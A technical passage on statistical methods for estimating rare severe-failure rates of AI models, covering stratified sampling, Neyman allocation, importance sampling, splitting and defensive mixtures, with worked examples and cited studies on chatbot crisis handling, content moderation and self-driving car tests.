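In stratified sampling, the test need not contain scenario types in the same proportions as real traffic, because the weights correct for the difference. Write Wₕ for the share of traffic that belongs to scenario type h, nₕ for the number of conversations graded from that type, and p̂ₕ for the share of them that fail. The estimate is

p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

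Suppose the evaluator finds 40 failures in 4,000 crises, one in 4,000 medication questions and none in 12,000 ordinary conversations. The estimate is 0.001 × 40/4,000 + 0.01 × 1/4,000 + 0, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁵.

Each p̂ₕ is correct on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes fixed in advance, as long as every type gets at least one conversation. Without the weights, the same test would give a failure rate of 0.2% (41 failures in 20,000 conversations), about 185 times the true rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, has 1,227 messages drawn in proportion to traffic and 373 selected because answering them requires memory of earlier messages. Its documentation warns that the pooled sets describe neither population, and it uses only the proportional set for rates that describe traffic.

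The variance of the stratified estimate is

Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

where pₕ is the true failure rate within the type. The evaluator cannot change Wₕ or pₕ, so the precision depends on how the budget is divided.

### Dividing 20,000 conversations

Proportional allocation gives each type the same share of the test as it has of traffic. In the running example, it guarantees exactly 20 crises, whereas a random sample might contain 12 or 30. Fixing the number of crises cuts the variance by only about 1%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the assistant fails in any of them.

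The best division follows from the variance formula. Grading one more conversation of type h lowers the variance by Wₕ²pₕ(1 − pₕ)/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)]. An evaluator who always adds the next conversation where this reduction is largest ends up with sample sizes in the proportions

nₕ ∝ Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work. The square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail score within the type. The table compares Neyman allocation with several alternatives.

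| Allocation | Ordinary use | Medication questions | Crises | Relative error | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (expected numbers) | 19,780 | 200 | 20 | 212% | none |
| Proportional | 19,780 | 200 | 20 | 211% | 1% |
| By share of failures | 200 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 200% | 11% |
| Equal | 6,667 | 6,667 | 6,667 | 38% | 31-fold |
| Neyman | 12,210 | 3,905 | 3,885 | 33% | 42-fold |

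A simple random sample would need about 850,000 conversations to match the Neyman allocation. The evaluator can now expect 39 failures among the crises, instead of 0.2.

Ordinary use gets 61% of the budget, even though it produces only 1% of the failures, because each ordinary conversation in the sample represents a large amount of traffic. If the evaluator divided the budget by share of failures, the sample would include only 200 ordinary conversations. A single failure among them would add 0.989/200, or about 0.5 percentage points, to an estimate that should be about 0.001%. Such a failure would almost never occur, but the error would be so large that it would account for nearly all of the estimate's variance.

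The Neyman figure of 33% also reflects a rare event of this kind. Together, the 12,210 ordinary conversations have about a 0.12% chance of containing a failure, and this possibility accounts for 61% of the remaining variance. In the other 99.88% of tests, the typical error is closer to 20%.

In the running example, equal allocation does almost as well as Neyman allocation without using any information about failure rates. This is partly luck, because the three values of Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) differ by only about a factor of three. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) recommends equal allocation as the default for a related problem, in which each example from a rare class gets more weight so that rare and common classes influence the result equally.

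The formula can also account for cost and severity. If crisis conversations need a clinician to grade them and are four times as expensive as other conversations, dividing each type's term by the square root of its cost halves their allocation relative to the other types. To estimate expected harm, an evaluator replaces the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail score with that of the harm. If a medication failure did twenty times as much damage as any other, medication questions would get about 83% of the budget.

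### Choosing an allocation without knowing the rates

Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each scenario type, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Rough guesses can be good enough, because the allocation depends on the square root of each rate, which reduces the effect of errors. Suppose the evaluator guesses a rate ten times too high for ordinary use and ten times too low for crises. The test then includes only 564 crisis prompts, but the relative error is 48%, still far below 212%.

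Another approach is to estimate the rates from a small pilot test and allocate the rest of the budget accordingly. This can go badly wrong when failures are rare. If the assistant fails in 1% of crises, a pilot of 200 crises will find no failures 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so a naive rule stops sampling crises and sets their failure rate to zero, which leaves out 90% of all failures. If the rule keeps sampling crises after every pilot that finds a failure, its estimate of the crisis failure rate is also biased, about 13% too low on average.

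A pilot of 200 medication questions finds no failure in 98% of tests, and a pilot of 200 ordinary conversations almost never finds one. If only the crisis pilot finds a failure, the naive rule would spend the whole remaining budget on crises. The resulting relative error is 209%, about the same as for a simple random sample.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) studies how to estimate how much harmful content moderators miss. It adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot so no estimated rate is zero. This worked for the paper's data, where violations made up at least 1% of comments. But in the running example, 200 safe answers plus the two imaginary ones would give every type an apparent failure rate of 0.5%. Ordinary use would then receive nearly all of the remaining budget because of its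 size.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, use a pilot to decide how many times to repeat each benchmark question. They pool the pilot results across questions, so a question with only right or only wrong answers still has a positive estimated variance. To keep the combined estimate unbiased, they collect at least one new answer to every question after the pilot and fix the weights of the pilot and later answers in advance. With an average of 8 to 64 answers per question, this reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% to 33.6% compared with repeating every question equally. Knowing the true success rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

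The simplest protection is to set a minimum allocation that applies regardless of the pilot results. If the evaluator reserves 2,000 conversations each for crises and medication questions and gives the other 16,000 to ordinary use, the relative error is 36%. The evaluator can choose this split without a pilot if they believe the two smaller types are much more dangerous than ordinary use.

TS-Neyman (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) adjusts the allocation after every result. It starts with at least two observations from each scenario type, then repeats three steps.

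1. For each type, draw a plausible variance at random from the range that fits the results so far.
2. Use that variance to calculate how much one more observation would reduce the variance of the overall estimate.
3. Sample from the type with the largest reduction, and update its range.

A type with few observations has a wide range of plausible variances, so it will sometimes get a high draw and be sampled again, even if all its results so far were safe. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the allocation approaches the Neyman proportions as the sample grows.

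They tested the method on an artificial population with five types, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%, using budgets of 100 to 2,000 observations. Its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was at most about 15% above that of an ideal allocation based on the true variances. The error from equal allocation was 36% to 49% above the ideal, and rules that relied on their early variance estimates had errors about 4 to 79 times the ideal.

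The results were similar on real data, where the task was to estimate how often a classifier mislabels online comments. TS-Neyman stayed within about 8% of the ideal, and equal allocation within about 21%. With 2,000 labels, a greedy rule based on early estimates took 1,506 of them from the comments the classifier was least confident about, compared with an ideal of 703.

These experiments are good evidence against trusting a small pilot, but they provide much less evidence about failures as rare as those in the running example. The lowest error rate in the artificial population was 200,000 times the failure rate of ordinary use. Thousands of ordinary conversations would probably produce no failure, so TS-Neyman's starting assumptions about the variance would largely determine how many more of them it sampled. Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimum quotas, because a method that optimises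 one average can neglect small groups that matter for safety.

### Forming the scenario types

The developer's content policies are a natural starting point for a list of scenario types. These policies mostly describe forbidden answers, but the evaluator has to sort conversations before the assistant answers, so they have to redefine those categories by what the user says. For example, "unsafe help with self-harm" might become "the user mentions wanting to hurt themselves".

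Incident reports can reveal situations that the policies overlook. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) turns incidents into precise questions by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count and over what period. For example, in conversations where US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, how many times a year does a chatbot encourage these thoughts or fail to discourage them? These conversations are a scenario type, and the harmful reply is the failure.

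Incident counts are a poor guide to how common or dangerous a scenario type is. News-based databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English, and their counts rise if journalists pay more attention or more people use the product. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for their example and found two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model's estimate of the number of harmful conversations in those reports was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, because some of the later reports described whole groups of users. An evaluator can use such reports to find scenario types, but should measure how often each type occurs in traffic and how often the assistant fails on it in tests.

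The scenario types must cover all traffic without overlapping. A suicidal user's question about a lethal dose could count as either a crisis or a medication question, so the evaluator needs a fixed rule, such as always giving crises priority. Prompts that fit no dangerous type go into ordinary use.

A classifier then has to sort the traffic, because finding the 3,885 crises in the Neyman allocation would require searching about 3.9 million conversations. Wei and colleagues show that even a poor classifier does not bias the estimate, because people still decide which items break the rules. It only increases the number of labels needed. In their study of six Reddit forums, stratifying by classifier score reduced the labels needed for a given precision by 15% to 42%.

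For the same reason, the evaluator should define the scenario type by the classifier's labels. "Crises" are then the conversations the classifier flags as crises, both in counting them and in drawing the test sample. Suppose half of the flagged conversations are ordinary use. The flagged type is then twice as large as the set of real crises and fails half as often, so its contribution to the overall rate is essentially unchanged. With the best allocation, the variance increases by only about 17%. Prompts written by crisis counsellors do not fit this definition, and their failure rate may differ from the flagged conversations' rate.

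Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the classifier's scores into bins that contain equal numbers of items. Such bins are too coarse for very rare failures. With eight bins and a perfect ranking, the top bin in the running example would contain all the crises and medication questions, along with about ten times as many ordinary conversations. The best allocation would reduce the variance about fivefold, instead of 42-fold. The evaluator should therefore put the small share of conversations with the highest scores in their own bin.

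If the evaluator measures the traffic shares by classifying only 20,000 random conversations, the estimated share of crises has a relative error of about 22%, and the relative error of the overall estimate rises from 33% to 38%. With a million conversations, the added error is negligible.

### Crises that the classifier misses

Missed crises harm the estimate more than false alarms do. If the classifier misses 10% of crises and counts them as ordinary use, the ordinary type contains about 10% of all failures instead of 1%, and its failure rate is 11 times as high. The estimator is still unbiased but much less reliable.

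The next table keeps the Neyman sample sizes and assumes that missed crises fail as often as detected ones.

| Crises missed by the classifier | Chance of a failure in the ordinary sample | Average estimate if there is none | Relative error | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 1% too low | 33% | 42-fold |
| 1% | 0.25% | 2% too low | 41% | 26-fold |
| 10% | 1.4% | 10% too low | 87% | 6-fold |
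| 30% | 3.8% | 28% too low | 144% | 2-fold |

With 10% of crises missed, nearly 99% of tests find no failure in ordinary use, and their estimates are about 10% too low on average. The remaining tests find one, which adds 0.989/12,210, or about 8 × 10⁻⁵, to the estimate. That is seven times the true rate. (Uncertainty about ordinary use also dominates any upper bound from this design.)

A miss rate above 10% is realistic. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model flagged 800 conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's safety classifier had detected 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 that it had missed. The clinicians did not check the 456, so the exact miss rate is unknown, but even if all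 456 were genuine, the classifier missed 80 out of 536, or 15%. Ash still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations, so most of these misses were not failures by the chatbot.

One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk, and the classifier did not flag the user's later messages written only in the code. Indirect language like this could also confuse an assistant, which would then fail more often in the crises the classifier missed than in those it detected. If the assistant failed three times as often in missed crises in the running example, the 10% of crises that the classifier missed would account for a quarter of all crisis failures, and the estimate would usually be about 24% too low.

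Checking for missed crises requires a large random sample. Clinicians also reviewed 600 random Ash conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The language model had flagged all six, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 54% to 100%. Crises are a tenth as common in the running example, so 600 random conversations would usually contain none.

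The 12,210 ordinary conversations in the Neyman allocation are a better check, because the evaluator is grading them anyway. If the miss rate is 10%, they have a 71% chance of containing at least one missed crisis but only a 1.4% chance of containing a failure. Graders should therefore record what each conversation was about as well as whether the assistant failed.

If a failure turns up in a missed crisis, the conversation must keep the weight of the type from which the evaluator drew it. Moving it to the crisis type, where it seems to belong, would reduce its weight about 350-fold and bias the estimate downwards.

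A better remedy is to create a borderline type from the conversations with the next-highest classifier scores. Suppose the next 1% of traffic contains 90% of the missed crises. The best allocation then has a relative error of 46%, compared with 78% for the best allocation without the borderline type.

### How Meta measures rare violations

Facebook has long used stratified sampling to estimate prevalence, the share of content views that show material breaking its rules. Schultz and Rosen (2018), in *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report*, explain that the company samples more views from contexts where violations are more likely, partly to reduce the uncertainty of the estimate. For example, if violations were more common in Groups than in the News Feed, it would sample views in Groups at a higher rate.

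Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes the method as "stratified or random sampling", depending on how often people view the content, but does not specify which method applies to which violations. For the rarest violations, such as terrorism and the sale of drugs or firearms, Meta publishes only an upper limit. It did the same for suicide and self-injury on Facebook in the last quarter of 2021, when the limit was 0.05% of views, about 45 times the severe-failure rate in the running example. Meta's figures therefore do not show that stratified sampling can precisely measure a rate near one in 100,000. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (March 2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence, but gave no new details about sampling.

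### Why ordinary benchmarks gain less

Stratified sampling helps much less when failures are common. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated models' scores on four benchmarks from small samples of graded answers. They had a weaker model answer every question ten times, then sorted the questions into five types by how much the meaning of its answers varied. They also used the consistency of its answers as a rough substitute for the unknown standard deviation within each type.

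With 70 graded answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with drawing questions uniformly at random. Across the four benchmarks, it needed an average of 22.9% fewer graded answers to reach the same precision.

Better guesses about the standard deviations would hardly have helped. In a more detailed test on one benchmark, the method's mean squared error averaged 83.7% of the error from uniform sampling, and an ideal allocation over the same five types averaged 82.8%. The gain was limited mainly because the types were too similar. If half of a benchmark's questions have an error rate of 10% and the other half 50%, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, and even perfect Neyman allocation reduces the variance by only 24%. In the running example, by contrast, the standard deviation for crises is more than 300 times that for ordinary use.

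Liu and colleagues also tried giving each question its own selection probability and matching weight, instead of grouping questions into scenario types. Neither of the two versions they tested outperformed uniform sampling. They attribute this to questions that the weaker model found easy but the tested model found difficult. These questions were unlikely to be selected, so the few that were had very large weights and made the estimate unstable. Grouping questions into types limits this problem because every question in a type has the same weight. Individual weights can still work with a suitable risk score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses them every day.

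## Sampling by predicted risk and correcting with weights

Stratified sampling treats all conversations within a scenario type alike, but some crises are far more dangerous than others. An evaluator who has a risk score for each conversation can use it to set that conversation's chance of entering the test and its weight. This is called risk-weighted sampling, or importance sampling. According to *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995), it was first used to estimate small probabilities around 1950, in work on nuclear shielding.

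The method can beat any stratified design when the risk score is good, but if the score misses one kind of failure, the estimate can be half the true failure rate and still have small error bars.

### Weighting each failure

As before, D(x) is the probability that prompt x arrives in real use, and e(x) is its elicitation probability. The evaluator chooses a proposal distribution Q, draws n prompts from it, grades one answer to each, and sets y to 1 for a severe failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) does not change the failure rate:

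p = Σ D(x) · e(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over prompts drawn from Q, so the evaluator can estimate it by

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) yᵢ, with w(x) = D(x)/Q(x)

A prompt that Q draws 50 times as often as users send it has a weight of 1/50. The estimate is unbiased if Q(x) is above zero for every prompt that users might send and that might cause a failure. If Q can never draw some of those prompts, the estimate omits their failures, and weighting can't correct for the omission.

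An evaluator with access to logs can compute the weights without knowing the natural probability of a particular conversation, which nobody knows, by giving each conversation in a pool of N a natural probability of 1/N. If the evaluator draws conversation i with probability qᵢ, its weight is 1/(N·qᵢ). In a pool of a million, a conversation with a 1 in 20,000 chance on each draw has a weight of 0.02. Like a poor classifier in stratified sampling, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection.

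An evaluator who knows the weights only up to a constant factor can divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Hesterberg advises against this for small probabilities, because the weights of safe answers then affect the result. In one simulation of an event with a 1% probability, dividing by the sum made the mean squared error about 60 times as large.

### The best proposal

Because y is either 0 or 1, the average of y² for a prompt is also e(x), and the variance of the estimate is

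Var(p̂) = (1/n) [Σ D(x)² e(x)/Q(x) − p²]

Moving a little probability from one prompt to another stops helping when D(x)²e(x)/Q(x)² is the same for all prompts. The best proposal is therefore

Q(x) ∝ D(x) √e(x)

For rare failures, this is Neyman allocation applied to single prompts. If all conversations of a type are equally risky, the relative error in the running example stays at 33%. It falls only if the score can separate risky from safe conversations within a type. If the score could pick out the 10% of crisis conversations, 10% of medication questions and 1% of ordinary conversations that contain all the failures, the relative error would fall to 6%.

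If the assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt, e(x) is either 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. The best proposal is then proportional to D(x)·e(x), which draws only failing prompts, in proportion to how often they occur under D. Every weighted result would equal p, so the variance would be zero. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing which prompts fail, but the evaluator can try to approximate it. It is also the right target if the evaluator repeats each prompt often enough to measure e(x) almost exactly.

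Sampling prompts in proportion to D(x)·e(x) is a mistake if the assistant's answers to the same prompt vary and the evaluator grades only one per prompt. The variance is then (pS − p²)/n, where S is the share of traffic in which a failure is possible. If every conversation has even a tiny chance of failure, S is 1 and the variance equals that of a simple random sample. This is why dividing the budget by share of failures did so badly in the stratified design.

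To estimate expected harm, the evaluator multiplies each weighted failure by its severity. If every failure on prompt x causes harm s(x), the best proposal is proportional to D(x)·s(x)·√e(x). A prompt's sampling weight therefore grows in proportion to severity, but only with the square root of the chance of failure.

Estimating the failure rate precisely and estimating expected harm precisely require different tests. Suppose again that a medication failure does twenty times as much damage as any other. The relative error for expected harm would be 107% with a test designed to measure the failure rate and 57% with one designed to measure harm. The relative error for the failure rate would be 33% with the first test and 64% with the second. An evaluator who has to report both should decide in advance which needs to be more precise.

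### Learning the proposal from failures

The evaluator does not know e(x) but can learn roughly where failures occur. The cross-entropy method does this in rounds, using the failures from one round to improve the proposal for the next. Kim and colleagues applied it to nine templates for school arithmetic problems. In one template, a juggler has some number of balls, of which a fraction are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. Changing the names and numbers produced about 100,000 problems per template, all equally likely, so the target distribution was known exactly.

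1. Start with a proposal that gives every possible value of each name and number the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of problems from the proposal and have the model answer each one several times. A problem counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong.
3. Calculate each value's share of the failures. Weight each failure by D/Q, so that a value does not gain merely because the proposal already favours it.
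4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards these shares. If the batch contains no failures, leave the proposal as it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix in some draws from the original distribution (10%, 30% or 50% of the total), then calculate the weighted estimate.

Suppose the last fraction has ten possible values, and one of them accounts for 82% of the failures. The proposal draws this value 10% of the time at first, about 17% after one round, and about 57% after ten rounds.

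The study tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. When a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures, the model kept making the same kind of mistake. Gpt-oss-20b often made a simple multiplication error when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Qwen made mistakes on a recipe with one cup of water because it converted the cup into teaspoons when the problem required only a ratio.

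The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for a confidence interval of the same width. This largest gain came from Gemini on one template, with a majority vote over 16 answers. With four answers, the gain on the same template was a factor of only 1.06. Kim and colleagues report gains for 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes, with 10% of draws taken from the original distribution. The median gain is just under 3, and only six are above 10. They report the best results over many batch and sample sizes, but an evaluator has to choose these settings in advance, so may gain less.

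Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently, so the elicitation probabilities move towards 0 or 1. At those values, D(x)·e(x) is the right target, and it is the one Kim and colleagues use. But an assistant in real use normally answers once, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting.

The study measured wrong answers to arithmetic problems, not harm. Its title refers to a reliability of 99.999%, or a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but the rates the study could estimate were higher. One of the lowest was 0.025%, about 23 times the rate in the running example. For pairs of model and template that produced no failures in a million runs, Kim and colleagues could only give an upper limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Real conversations are much harder to describe than a template with a few blanks. An evaluator could use features such as topic,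 language and the user's apparent age, but the method can only find patterns that those features capture.

ARC, the Alignment Research Center, tested importance sampling on much rarer events in very small language models. In each event, the model chose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The true probabilities of these events ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. One method used the model's gradients to change how often each token appeared at each position in the prompt. Another took a random walk through whole prompts, favouring those that made the target token more likely. Using computation equivalent to about 65,000 model runs, both outperformed random sampling and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. But ARC's prompts were random sequences of independent tokens, and the failures it tested were single tokens that a filter could easily block.

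*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out a weakness in that comparison. For the rarest outputs, the importance samplers often found no prompt that triggered them and estimated their probability as zero. ARC's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, so ARC first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real assistant would not know.

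### Approaching a failure in stages

Splitting is a way to make progress before the test has found any severe failures. It needs a grader that scores how bad each answer is, instead of only passing or failing it. The evaluator sets a series of increasingly severe levels, F₁ to Fₘ, where Fₘ is the failure threshold, and writes the failure rate as a product:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

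Suppose a tenth of prompts reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on for four levels. If 30 of 200 prompts beyond the fourth level reach the failure threshold, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 30/200, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Each factor is at least 0.1, so a few hundred prompts per level can estimate it reasonably well. A random sample would need about 67,000 prompts to contain one failure on average.

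The difficulty is getting prompts from beyond each level in the right proportions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RareTrap, which begins with 1,000 random prompts and sets the first level so that the worst 100 answers reach it. It then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those answers until it has 900 new ones, rejecting any change that takes the answer back below the level. The worst tenth of the new set determines the next level, and the process repeats until the level reaches the failure threshold.

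This works only if the changes keep the prompts in their natural proportions, which requires an explicit formula for the prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore created an artificial distribution. They draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution, and a fixed rule uses a second model's internal representation of words to turn these numbers into a 40-token prompt. A slight change to the numbers changes the prompt.

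Eshra and colleagues looked for extremely long or repetitive answers, which are not severe failures in the sense used here. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RareTrap used 3,700 prompts to estimate the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens at 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. A random sample of 3,700 prompts would produce only about one such answer. They compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four other cases, and its average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling each time. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

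These probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, not to real use. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of those prompts, an implausibly high rate for ordinary traffic. The estimates also depend heavily on the second model. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the second model, the estimated probability of an overlong answer from one Nemotron model fell from 55% to under 1%. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

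Using splitting to estimate an assistant's severe-failure rate would require a realistic model of how users write, and errors in that model would bias the estimate. It would also require severity scores that rise as prompts get closer to causing a severe failure. If an assistant gives perfect advice about every drug except one, the scores for the other drugs don't help find the exception.

### Weighted tests of self-driving cars

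Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same problem, because crashes are rare. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built a simulated highway from recordings of human drivers in Michigan. The vehicles around the test car behave as those drivers did in natural mode, while the weighted version occasionally makes one of them more likely than a human driver to attempt a dangerous manoeuvre.

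At each step, the simulation rates every manoeuvre the nearby vehicles could make by multiplying its natural probability by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. This product has the same form as D(x)·e(x). The vehicle with the highest rating then draws its next manoeuvre from a mixture of natural behaviour and behaviour chosen in proportion to the ratings, while the others drive naturally. If a crash follows, the researchers divide its weight by how many times more likely they made that sequence of manoeuvres.

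Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, each on drives of 400 metres. To reach the same precision, the first needed about 500 times fewer drives than with natural driving, and the second about 6,000 times fewer. The second car crashed in 4.6% of the weighted drives, compared with about one in six million natural drives. After weighting, the rates for all five types of crash matched those from natural driving within the test's precision.

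This is stronger evidence for importance sampling than the arithmetic study, because the events were much rarer and the researchers could check the answer against a long natural simulation. But the check confirms the weighting only for the simulated highway. Real drivers may behave differently, and the recordings covered only dry roads in daylight.

The researchers changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car, which also kept the weights from varying too much. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for all its altered choices. If a test doubled the probability of each of 20 choices, a drive that included all 20 would have a weight of about one in a million, and other drives could have very different weights. The same problem can arise in a simulated conversation of 20 turns. An evaluator would do better to change how often conversations start in dangerous situations and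 let the simulated user behave naturally afterwards.

### A region the proposal hardly visits

Suppose half of the failures in the running example come from a kind of conversation with a low risk score. These conversations make up 0.1% of traffic and fail at a rate of 0.555%, but only one in a million draws from the proposal is of this kind. The overall failure rate is still 1.11 × 10⁻⁵.

The chance that 20,000 draws include no such conversation is (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 98%. When that happens, the estimate covers only the other half of the failures and comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻⁶. If its relative error is 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. This interval excludes the true rate, and nothing in the results indicates a problem.

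The estimator is still unbiased because rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average. About one run in 9,000 finds a failure in the neglected region. That failure gets a weight of 1,000, so the estimated overall rate is about 5%, or 4,500 times the true rate. An evaluator who runs the test only once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

The usual protection is to draw a share λ of the test from the target distribution itself, as Kim and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both did. Hesterberg calls the result a defensive mixture:

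Q′(x) = (1 − λ)Q(x) + λD(x)

Q′(x) is always at least λD(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With 10% natural traffic, the largest weight is 10. Hesterberg also shows that the variance can be at most about 1/λ times that of a simple random sample, and generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In the original running example, where the best proposal misses nothing, mixing in 10% natural traffic raises the relative error only from 32.7% to 32.8%. In the modified example, however, it gives little protection.

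| Source of the 20,000 draws | Expected visits to the region | Expected failures there | Chance of finding none | Relative error of the overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural traffic only | 20 | 0.11 | 89% | 212% |
| Proposal only | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | about 4,700% |
| Proposal with 10% natural traffic | 2 | 0.011 | 99% | 472% |
| Proposal with 50% natural traffic | 10 | 0.06 | 95% | 212% |
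| Proposal with 10% from the region | 2,000 | 11 | practically zero | 16% |

With 10% natural traffic, the test will probably include prompts from the region, but it has only about a 1% chance of finding a failure there. Nearly all runs still produce an estimate of half the true rate. Even with 50% natural traffic, the relative error is no lower than that of a simple random sample. Only the last design solves the problem, and it requires the evaluator to know about the region in advance.

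The cross-entropy method can create such a gap by itself. *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides (Owen, 2018), gives an example with two independent standard normal quantities. The rare event is that at least one exceeds 6, which can happen in two equally likely ways. After ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the proposal had moved towards just one of them, and the estimate was about half the true probability. The first extreme values happened to pull the proposal in one direction, so later draws produced more extreme values of the same kind. The method worked when the rare event required both quantities to exceed 6, because there was then only one region to find.

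Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this kind of error can stay hidden. In their example, a normally distributed quantity causes a failure if it is very high or very low, and the proposal focuses on high values. The true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer. Yet with high probability, the estimate settles on the chance of a high value alone, and the error calculated from the data looks moderate. If failures occur above 4 and below −3, low values are the more common cause, and the evaluator would report only about 2% of the true failure rate. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting carries the same risk, because the later prompts all descend from those that passed the first levels.

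Evaluators can run into the same problem when they apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its prompts, as Angell and colleagues do. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this "under-coverage". *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports large errors on coding tasks where failures took several forms.

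If the evaluator knows of several kinds of failure, they can build a separate proposal for each and sample from a mixture of these proposals. Owen cites work on about 5,000 ways an electrical grid could fail. For an assistant, one part of the mixture might favour overdose questions, another users who seem to be losing touch with reality, and another suicidal users who write in indirect language. Each weight uses the prompt's total probability under the whole mixture, so prompts that fit two parts aren't double counted. The mixture covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of.

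### What the weights can reveal

Some problems do show up in the weights. The most common check is the effective sample size:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 if a single weight dominates. It is meant to show how the variance of the weighted estimate compares with that of plain sampling (Elvira, 2018).

Owen demonstrates the check by estimating the chance that a software project takes more than 70 days. The project has ten tasks, each of which takes a random amount of time. An obvious proposal makes every task take four times as long on average. With 10,000 simulated projects, this gave an effective sample size of only 4.9, and one project held 43% of the total weight. Because the effective sample size was so low, Owen then tried lengthening only the four tasks that would delay the whole project if they ran late.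 With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,500 and the estimated probability was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

A high effective sample size is weak evidence that an estimate is precise, because the formula doesn't depend on which conversations failed. In the running example, a simple random sample has the maximum effective sample size of 20,000 but a relative error of 212%, while the best proposal has an effective sample size of only about 12,500 and a relative error of 33%.

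Applying the formula to the failures alone is more informative. If the best proposal finds 39 failures, all in crises, their weights are equal and the effective number of failures is 39. One additional failure on a medication question, with ten times the weight, lowers it to about 17. The evaluator would know that a fifth of the estimate depends on a single conversation, and could collect more medication questions before trusting the result.

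These checks use only the weights of the sampled conversations, so they cannot detect a region from which no conversation was sampled. In the modified example, the weight of 1,000 appears only in the 2% of runs that include a conversation from the neglected region.

The average weight is a poor check for whether Q misses a small share of traffic. It has an expected value of 1 if Q can reach all traffic, and about 0.999 if Q misses 0.1% of it. If the other weights vary as much as they do under the best proposal, the average has a standard error of about 0.0055, so a shortfall of 0.001 is far too small to notice.

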